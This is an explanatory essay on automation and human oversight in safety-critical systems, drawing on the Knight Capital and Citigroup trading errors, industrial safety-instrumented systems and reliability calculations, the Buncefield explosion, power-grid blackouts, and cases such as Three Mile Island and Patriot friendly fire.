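Knight received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 on August 1. From about 8:01, in response to eligible orders for pre-market trading, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Asking why a retired function was producing errors would have brought them close to the cause of the problem, but the wording was unlikely to alarm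 anyone who knew that Power Peg was long out of use.

### Orders without an end

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys 100 at a time. A working counter falls to 900 after the first purchase and to zero after the tenth, and the router stops. Without a counter, the router acts as if all 1,000 shares were still to be bought, and it keeps buying until somebody intervenes. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS, so Power Peg could not stop itself.

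While processing just 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades per customer order and 1,500 trades a second. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy.

The loss works out at an average of about $10 million a minute. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) gave the same rate from the firm's first estimate, and *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported Knight's final figure of $461.1 million. Much of the damage came after the buying, when Knight had to sell shares whose prices it had pushed up. The SEC found that in 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the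 price moved by over 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14.

A fall in a share index triggers market-wide circuit breakers, but Knight's orders had little effect on the index because they pushed some stocks up and others down.

### Watching without being able to block

Knight's staff noticed the problem, so in the terms used for weapons, they were on the loop. Senior employees saw large positions building up as the market opened. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that the exchange contacted the firm within minutes and that some employees sent alarmed messages to managers.

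Knight's staff were watching a monitor called PMON, which displayed positions only after trades had taken place. It did not show the limits on those positions, so viewers had to know them already. It sent no automatic alerts and could not block an order. It also lagged and gave inaccurate figures when trading volume was high, which was when staff most needed it.

The unwanted shares went into an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Even a block at $100 million would have saved the firm. It would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds, and if Knight had lost the same 7% on that position as it did overall,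 it would have lost $7 million.

The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly see where the new ones were coming from. The router kept trading while they searched for the fault. Unnamed people in FA Magazine's *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* said staff went through eight sets of software before they found it.

In one attempted repair, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC does not give their reasons, but returning to the previous version is a common response when problems start on the day new software is released. The previous version contained Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the seven servers began making the same error as the eighth. If the router spread its orders evenly, the repair raised the share of flagged orders affected from one in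 eight to all of them.

Trading volume on the exchange rose in a way consistent with a worsening fault. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues calculated that volume in all stocks was 12% above the average of the previous seven days in the first minute, 116% above it by the third minute, and six times higher than usual at 9:58. The SEC's account does not include the time of the failed repair, so it is unclear how much of the increase the repair caused.

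Knight could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. This would have been safe because the router would have sent no more orders, although Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. It would also have lost some business and been embarrassed. Somebody had to decide to accept those consequences, but Knight had no procedures for such an incident and no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they were baffled, because a single command usually stops everything. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, which acted when losses passed a limit, but it had not built one for SMARS.

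### Speed and management

Around nine-tenths of the loss came after people could reasonably have acted. At the average rate of loss, a shutdown after five minutes would have kept the total to about $50 million, and probably less, since the router traded more slowly at the start. INSEAD Knowledge attributed the accident to the gap between fast, faulty computers and slower people trying to catch up, which describes the first minute or two well. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader whom Silver-Greenberg and colleagues interviewed, said he would have been surprised if the malfunction had lasted even that long.

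Automation let the error repeat at high speed. A clerk placing one wrong trade every ten seconds would have made 270 in 45 minutes, and would probably have asked someone why the orders never ended. The other causes were management failures. Knight kept unused code on live servers for nine years and did not retest it after changing it. Other groups in the firm had written procedures for installing software, but the SMARS team had none.

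Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after it used test data to rehearse disaster recovery over a weekend. On Monday morning, one of its desks was still using that data to generate price quotes. Knight then restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to that system, but according to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and it responded to earlier incidents by preventing only "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

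Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on a blog about running large websites, objects to treating the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with a rule. The failures it listed are easy to see afterwards, but listing them does not explain why people's actions made sense to them at the time, when they had several goals and several screens to attend to. Aviation has the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents separately from the regulator, but electronic trading has no equivalent.

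The objection is strongest on why nobody disconnected the router, because the public record has no testimony from the people in the room, and they may have had reasons an outsider cannot guess. A second technician might also have missed the eighth server, and staff might have ignored a better-designed email. But a limit that blocks orders does not depend on what anyone understood or noticed that morning, so we need to know much less about the people involved to claim that one would have contained the loss.

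*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly or rigidly for people to intervene. Knight's accident fits the first condition well, because the old code, the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless alone. It fits the second less well, because people had 45 minutes to intervene.

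Min and Borch also draw on more optimistic research on organizations, such as aircraft carriers, that do dangerous work with few accidents. These organizations report small failures and learn from them, which Knight did only narrowly after October 2011. But most are public bodies without competitors, so a trading firm has more reason to cut corners. Min and Borch add that one firm's caution can make the whole market less stable, as probably happened when firms withdrew during the flash crash. That concern hardly applies to Knight, because SMARS normally handled about 1% of American share trading, and the market would have been calmer without it on August 1.

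### A rule already in force

The law already required the controls that Knight lacked. The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed to systematically limit" their financial exposure. They must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset capital limit, as well as orders that are too large, are too far from the market price, or appear to be duplicates.

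Pre-trade limits act before an order leaves the firm, and different limits catch different errors. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let nearly all of them through. A check for duplicates would have caught them, and so would a limit on the firm's total exposure. Knight had a price control that kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price, but it did not apply to the 212 customer orders, because they had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction.

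Knight believed that it complied with the rule. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. When the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires in March 2012, he did not notice that he was certifying only that Knight had "processes" to comply, rather than that it did comply.

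Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance before then, so the order was the best available indication of what it expected. By then Knight was no longer independent. Outside investors had taken most of the company in a $400 million rescue within days of the accident, and in July 2013 it merged with a competitor, Getco.

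### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

An error at Citigroup's London trading business ten years later was a better test of pre-trade limits, because the bank had many of them. On May 2, 2022, a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was to sell $444 billion of shares. Two regulators investigated, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree closely.

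The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software had replaced the missing index price with −1. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale. This was a small common-cause failure, because the missing market data also weakened a second check. The warning about the size of the whole basket displayed a message that the software could not find the value.

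A window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode all of them with one click. Another 65 were hard blocks, which nobody at the desk can override. The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders in the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
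| Refused by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks immediately removed more than half of the basket's value. They missed the rest because they applied a $2 billion limit to each stock separately, and no hard block applied to the basket as a whole. Like Knight, Citigroup already had the control it needed in another part of the firm. Its New York desk had had a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and the 2022 limit of $4 billion would have cancelled the entire basket.

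The algorithm's slowness also protected the bank. It was designed to spread its sales over the day according to the usual pattern of trading, so it could not speed itself up like the program behind the large sale of May 2010. It still sold 24 times the intended amount in about 14 minutes. A European share index fell by about 4% in the first five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

The human monitors did worse than the automatic blocks. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and its replacements did not pass on the 284 alerts they received about very large orders. Meanwhile, they were calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team did not email a warning until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the mistake by chance while checking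 a junior colleague's work in the bank's risk system, which showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. The trader then needed several attempts to cancel the order.

The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The PRA had been warning the bank about its trading controls since 2018.

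Limits also need maintenance. One of the automatic controls suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. On May 2 the control stopped only eight orders. The PRA also found that equity derivatives traders had changed a maximum trade value in another of the bank's systems 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, without the approval bank policy required.

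Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had restored the 5% threshold, cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million and set a $4 billion hard block on baskets for the London desk. A mistaken $3.9 billion basket spread over several hundred stocks could still pass that block, even though it would be nearly three times what the bank sold by accident in 2022. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but also stop more genuine trades, and traders whose trades keep getting stopped will press for a higher limit.

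## Why do industrial safety systems lower risk by leaving people out?

Chemical plants and refineries face the same trade-off with automatic shutdowns that Citigroup faced with its trading limits. A needless shutdown interrupts production, but a failure to shut down can kill people. Engineers in these industries have methods for calculating how reliable a shutdown needs to be, and they usually find that a system that acts without anyone's approval is the better choice.

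### Sensor, logic solver and valve

A safety-instrumented system has three parts. A sensor measures a quantity such as pressure, temperature or liquid level. A logic solver, which can be a set of relays or a specialized computer, compares the measurement with a limit that engineers chose in advance. If the measurement crosses the limit, a final element, usually a valve, brings the process to a safe state by cutting off the feed or releasing pressure. In many designs, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the air supply fails.

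Plants also have an ordinary control system, which adjusts valves and heaters all day to keep the process running well. The safety system acts only when something goes wrong. Faults in the ordinary controls are a common cause, so engineers keep the two systems separate. If both took their readings from one level gauge and it stuck at half full, the controls would keep filling the tank and the safety system would not shut off the flow.

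Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern the design of these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process industries such as oil, gas and chemicals. A company may still rely on an operator, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) points out that an operator who has to act is part of the safety system and adds to its chance of failure. HSE typically assumes that an operator of a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred.

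Even one in ten is optimistic if the operator has to hurry. Suppose a reactor will burst 90 seconds after an alarm sounds. In that time the operator has to work out which of several faults is responsible, decide that it justifies stopping production, and reach the right control. A logic solver can close a fast valve in a few seconds without identifying the fault, because closing the valve is the right response to all of them.

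### The chance of failing when needed

A safety system is idle nearly all the time, so it can be broken for months before anyone finds out. A valve that is stuck open looks the same as a working valve that is open. Engineers call this kind of fault a dangerous undetected failure and look for it with proof tests, in which staff simulate the dangerous condition and check that the valve closes.

The usual measure of reliability is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not work when it is needed. The IEC standards divide this probability into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

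| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the system reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity* explains that IEC 61511 does not apply below SIL 1. HSE puts the typical operator's reliability right at that boundary.

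Consider a system whose parts together suffer two dangerous undetected failures per million hours, and which staff test once a year. That rate is unremarkable, since The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations Easy or Difficult* (2023) lists rates from 0.05 to 25 per million hours. Let *λ* be the failure rate and *T* the time between tests, 8,760 hours. The probability that the system has already failed *t* hours after a test is about *λt*. It starts at zero and reaches *λT*, or 0.0175, just before the next test, so on average it is half of that:

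*λT*/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088.

The system has about a 0.9% chance of failing when it is needed, which is within SIL 2. If the process crosses the limit once every ten years, the system will fail to stop it about once every 1,100 years. Testing every six months would halve the risk.

Now suppose the managers required an operator to approve each shutdown. The shutdown would then fail if either the operator or the equipment failed. With HSE's typical figure for operators, the combined probability of failure is about 0.11, which is too high even for SIL 1, and the plant would have an unprotected event about once in ninety years. With HSE's best figure, it would have one about once in 530 years. The operator might prevent some needless shutdowns, but under the typical figure, necessary shutdowns would fail twelve times as often as they would without the approval step.

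People are more useful before the automatic system has to act. Many plants set an alarm below the automatic limit so that the operator can correct the process first. If the process would otherwise reach the limit once in ten years, an operator who succeeds nine times in ten reduces that to once in a hundred years. An operator's mistake rarely does harm because the valve will close anyway, provided that the alarm and the valve use separate sensors. Engineers leave people out of only the last step, and they still need people to design, test and repair the equipment.

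### Two channels and what they share

A plant can install a second set of equipment, called a channel, so that either channel can stop the process. If the two failed independently, the chance that both had failed *t* hours after a test would be (*λt*)². Over the year this averages (*λT*)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is some 85 times better than a single channel. (The divisor is 3, not 4, because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the test.)

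Real channels can fail together. One technician may set both sensors wrongly on the same morning, or the same dirt may block both of their pipes. Engineers allow for such common-cause failures with a fraction *β*, the share of failures that disable both channels at once. The probability of failure on demand is then roughly

((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2.

With *β* at 5%, the first term is about 0.00009 and the second about 0.00044, for a total of about 0.0005. Over four fifths of the remaining risk comes from common causes, and the pair is only about 16 times better than one channel. A third identical channel would add very little, because if the same 5% of failures disabled all three, the total would still be about 0.00044. Engineers can usually gain more by reducing *β*, for example by using a different type of sensor in the second channel or having different people maintain it.

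With one demand every ten years, the pair would fail when needed about once in 19,000 years. This happens to be close to Marsh's estimate for overlapping false alarms of a missile attack. Unlike hers, the engineers' formula includes common causes, but its result depends heavily on the fraction of failures that share a cause, which is hard to measure. The 61508 Association's guide lists fractions of 1%, 5% and 10%. Going from 1% to 10% raises the pair's probability of failure on demand fivefold, from about 0.0002 to 0.001.

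### Voting and spurious trips

A second channel also gives the plant another way to shut down by mistake. Such a shutdown stops production, and restarting is itself dangerous because temperatures and levels pass through unusual values while staff carry out many steps by hand. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people while staff were restarting a unit.

Engineers can reduce spurious trips by making the channels vote. The table compares four arrangements, using the same failure rate, yearly test and 5% common-cause fraction as before. It also assumes that each channel gives a false signal once in twenty years, and that staff repair the channel within a day if the plant keeps running. The figures are illustrative.

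| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | Once in 20 years |
| Either of two | 0.0005 | Once in 10 years |
| Both of two | 0.017 | Once in 400 years |
| Any two of three | 0.0007 | Once in 400 years |

Requiring both of two channels to signal danger before a shutdown nearly eliminates spurious trips but doubles the chance of missing a real danger, because one dead channel prevents the shutdown. Requiring two of three channels keeps both risks low but means more equipment to buy and test. The choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A Norwegian method presented in *PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2007) therefore calculates both the chance of failure on demand and the production lost to spurious trips.

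Launch under attack uses a two-out-of-two vote, meaning that both kinds of sensor must agree, which suits a system whose spurious trip would start a nuclear war. Spurious trips are usually tolerable at a chemical plant, so its designers can choose the arrangement least likely to miss a danger.

### Evidence from operating plants

Engineers can't confirm a figure like 0.0088 by watching one system, because at one demand every ten years a plant would wait about 1,100 years for a single failure. They pool maintenance and test records from many sites instead. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF publishes such data in a handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021). According to SINTEF, this edition draws on far more operating experience than the 2013 edition and gives separate failure rates for several kinds of sensor and valve, depending on size, measuring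 principle or the fluid involved.

Common-cause failures have turned out to be more frequent than many designers assumed. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) estimated the common-cause fraction for different types of equipment from some 12,000 maintenance notifications at six onshore and offshore petroleum facilities. The fractions were higher than those in many other data sources. In the two-channel example, an increase in this fraction from 5% to 10% would nearly double the chance of failure.

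These records are good evidence about components but weaker evidence about whole installations. The companies that supply the records presumably keep better ones than most, and may maintain their equipment better. An average failure rate for a level switch is also little help in assessing a site where staff have left the switch disabled.

### The overflow at Buncefield

On the night of December 10, 2005, a pipeline was filling a gasoline tank at the Buncefield oil depot, northwest of London. The tank had two protections against overfilling. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and could set off three alarms as the tank filled. An independent switch, set at a higher level, should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm.

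*Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator for major accident hazards, reconstructs the accident. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., and since all three alarms depended on its reading, none could sound. The switch did not work either. Gasoline began to spill from the tank's roof at 5:37, and a cloud of vapor spread over neighboring sites. The vapor exploded just after six, probably because of a spark from a fire pump that staff had just started. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

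The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The maintenance contractor never properly identified the cause.

The switch had a test lever. Staff raised it to simulate a full tank, then returned it to the horizontal, where a padlock should have held it. Without a padlock, the lever could drop to a lower position, which disabled the switch. The lower position was for tanks that needed a low-fuel warning and had no use here. The manufacturer had not explained any of this to the installer, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was to prevent tampering and left it off.

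The formula *λT*/2 is based on the assumption that each proof test leaves the system working until a component fails. At Buncefield, the test itself could disable the switch until somebody checked the lever, so more frequent tests would have created more chances to disable it.

Demands on the switch were also far more frequent than one in ten years. Fourteen sticking episodes in a little over three months amount to about 50 a year. If one in ten of these would have led to an overflow without the switch, it would have faced five demands a year. Even a working switch with a failure probability of 0.0088 would have let a tank overflow about once in 23 years. The depot handled four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s. When storage was short, supervisors sometimes let the level rise past the second or even the third alarm.

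The gauge and the switch for stopping the flow each made the other's weakness seem more tolerable, because an unreliable gauge or a disabled switch matters less if the other device works. The Competent Authority found that management had never examined how unreliable the two were together.

The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing, but they normally relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was filling up. Their single screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for this tank was at or near the back of the stack. Some supervisors did not know that the emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected. According to a paper published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauging system could also compare the expected and measured movement of fuel and raise an alarm if they differed, but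 nobody had set this function up correctly for the tank. The Competent Authority, however, attributes a similar capability only to later versions of the system.

After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, which protects the switch even if the people testing it do not understand the danger. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board asked for stronger automatic protection throughout the industry. Its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* emphasized high-integrity systems that keep fuel in the tank. The Competent Authority repeated the Texas City inquiry's conclusion that such protection should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on operators responding to alarms. Buncefield supports that conclusion, but also shows how much an automatic system depends on people who understand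 it well enough to maintain it.

### Triton

In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers were Schneider Electric Triconex models, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The lecture notes *OT Security Notes* (2026) describe Triton as the first known malware designed to attack safety systems. The attackers seem to have wanted to disable the plant's protection so they could cause physical damage. They failed, and the safety system shut the plant down safely.

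Here, the safe state meant that a disturbance in the controllers ended in a shutdown instead of an explosion. But the plant's owners could not count on that outcome, because more capable malware might have left the controllers running and unable to respond to a real danger.

Failure rates don't help estimate the risk of such an attack, because components fail at random, whereas an intruder can choose the moment and disable every identical channel at once. Protection then depends on keeping the intruder out. In an alert about Triton, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants not to connect a laptop from another network to the safety network without cleaning it first. It also told them to remove and secure the key that puts the controllers into programming mode. A shutdown still needs no human approval, but someone has to turn the key before anyone can change the rules that trigger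 it, and delay at that point does no harm.

### Protection that loads the next machine

Safety-instrumented systems succeed only partly because they are automated. They also work in favorable conditions. The process they protect has a safe state, which Perimeter did not have. Each system has a narrow function, and HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* requires companies to show a direct link between the system and the hazard it guards against. Engineers can estimate how often the system will be needed, staff can test it regularly without causing an accident, and it shares no parts with the controls whose failure it has to catch. At Buncefield, neglect removed several of these conditions. A power grid can lose its safe state even when every relay works as designed.

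A protective relay disconnects a power line or generator when a measurement such as current or voltage crosses a limit. This keeps the equipment safe, since a disconnected line cannot overheat, but the electricity the line was carrying shifts at once to other lines. Suppose three identical lines share a load of 210 megawatts (MW) equally, and each relay trips at 100 MW. If a tree touches one line and its relay disconnects it, the other two have to carry 105 MW each, so their relays disconnect them too. The relays have protected all three lines, but the city the lines supplied has no power. With a load of 190 MW, the two remaining lines would have carried 95 MW each and stayed in service.

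Grid operators try to keep enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the loss of any single component, a rule called the N-1 criterion. The relays are safe for the grid as a whole only while this margin exists, but they don't measure it.

#### North America, August 14, 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 began when high-voltage lines touched trees in Ohio. As lines disconnected, the remaining ones carried more current. Heavy current and low voltage on one major line then produced the same reading as a distant short circuit, so its relay disconnected it even though it had no fault. Starting at about 4:06 p.m., the outages spread across the northeastern United States and into Canada within seven minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, and 263 power plants shut down. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report*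 (2003) estimates that about 50 million people lived in the affected area, some of whom waited two days for power.

Cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the larger blackout, and the investigators thought the situation had been manageable for hours. Many grids make such cuts automatically to prevent large blackouts. If generators cannot meet demand, the frequency of the current drops, and automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers until supply and demand balance again.

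Load shedding can fail if the imbalance is too large. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, describes a recent case. An overloaded line disconnected, and the two remaining connections to the area tripped in response. Generation and demand in the isolated area were so far out of balance that its grid collapsed immediately, although load shedding had started.

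#### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 spread differently, through excessively high voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. The 49 investigators came from regulators and grid operators, including Spain's operator, and two experts from unaffected operators led them.

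The mechanism depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Under the Spanish rules of the time, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it therefore did less to hold the voltage down. As the voltage rose, overvoltage relays disconnected other plants, and the voltage rose further.

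Voltage began to rise at many points on the Spanish grid around 12:32 p.m. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) records the first major loss at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several provinces over the next two seconds. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Spain and Portugal, with more than 50 million people, lost power seconds later.

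Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but did not help. Its designers had planned for a shortage of generation and a falling frequency. Disconnecting customers can make an overvoltage worse, because their equipment stops absorbing reactive power and the lines that served them carry less load. The automatic defenses were wrongly specified, since they responded correctly to a measurement that did not identify the danger.

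Slow human action also contributed to the blackout. Operators in Spain connected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and did not have time to reconnect it. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel's simulations indicate larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

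In *The SO presents its report* (2025), the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had blamed the power plants. It concluded that the plants that set off the cascade had disconnected before the voltage was high enough for the rules to allow it, and that conventional plants had not absorbed the reactive power they should have. The panel's findings partly support this. Some relays were set to trip below the required voltage, and some tripped at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Several large conventional generators also absorbed too little reactive power.

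But Red Eléctrica had an interest in that explanation, and the panel listed more causes. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe stops at 420. Some generators only had to stay connected up to 435, so even a relay with the correct setting left almost no margin. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, adds that the grid's safety margins had narrowed over time and no one had addressed the problem. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that data on some of the disconnections were still missing when the panel issued its first report in October 2025. Some details may never be clear, since the final report still lists the reasons some small wind and solar units disconnected as unknown.

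The panel wants grid operators to check relay settings so that plants stay connected through short voltage spikes, and it wants new small solar installations to stay connected too. Each plant's owner would have to accept a slightly higher risk of damage so that other plants stay below their limits. An owner who sets the relay cautiously protects expensive equipment and bears only a tiny share of the cost of a blackout. The trading firms that switched off their programs during the flash crash were in a similar position. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and it urged regulators to use penalties and payments to make plant owners follow the rules.

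## Would a person in the loop have done better?

Autonomy raised the risk only if the same task would have gone better on average with a person deciding, counting the times the person would have been wrong. After an accident with an automatic system, it is usually easy to find a moment when someone could have prevented it, but that doesn't show that autonomy caused the harm.

The automated system also has to be compared with the people who would actually have done the job, given their training, their screens and the time they had. An engineer who already knew the cause would have disconnected Knight's router at once, but the staff on duty removed the code from the seven servers where it was working.

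### Operators who overruled or misread the machine

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly. Just after 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Within two seconds the safety system had shut down the turbine, according to the official account reproduced in TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The reactor shut down moments later. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut.

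After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators soon cut the flow sharply because a gauge showed the water level rising and they had been trained to fear overfilling the system. But the reactor was losing water, and about half of its core melted.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that wrong decisions by the operating staff had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident, and that their training had left them unprepared. The American Institute of Physics reported at the time that the commission saw the main causes as "people-related problems and not equipment problems" but did not put all the blame on the operators.

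The plant would have done better that morning if nobody had been able to throttle the emergency pumps. But the automatic system had no way to deal with the stuck valve. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor who had recently arrived suspected that the valve was leaking and had someone close another valve in the same pipe, which stopped the leak.

The case of the USS *Vincennes* is less clear. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically, but the captain decided to fire. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's recorded data showed the aircraft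 climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship and sending a military one. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

A fully automatic ship would have spared the airliner under some firing rules but not others. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved everyone on board. A rule that allowed firing at any approaching aircraft that did not answer radio warnings would have had the same result as the captain's decision, because the airliner did not answer.

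### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defense system was largely automatic, with crews supervising it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) recounts that Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that the system had classified the aircraft as attacking missiles.

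The batteries also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. Two of their eleven engagements were mistakes, an 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The rate per opportunity for error was far lower, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, and the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many opportunities, even a very rare error was likely to occur.

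The board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind. But in Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training for the officers who controlled the batteries had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

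The board recommended giving operators more control, but that would probably have helped only if they had also had better information. The electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and a battery often had only weak links to other units. An operator with a veto but no other source of information would have had only the system's wrong label to go on. People deciding for themselves also made this kind of mistake. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

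### The tasks that automation leaves to people

The Patriot officers' loss of skill fits an argument from twenty years earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who want to eliminate the unreliable operator still leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate, including rare emergencies. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than normal, but the operator has had less practice than someone who controls the process by hand every day.

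Bainbridge described several ways in which supervision weakens the supervisor:

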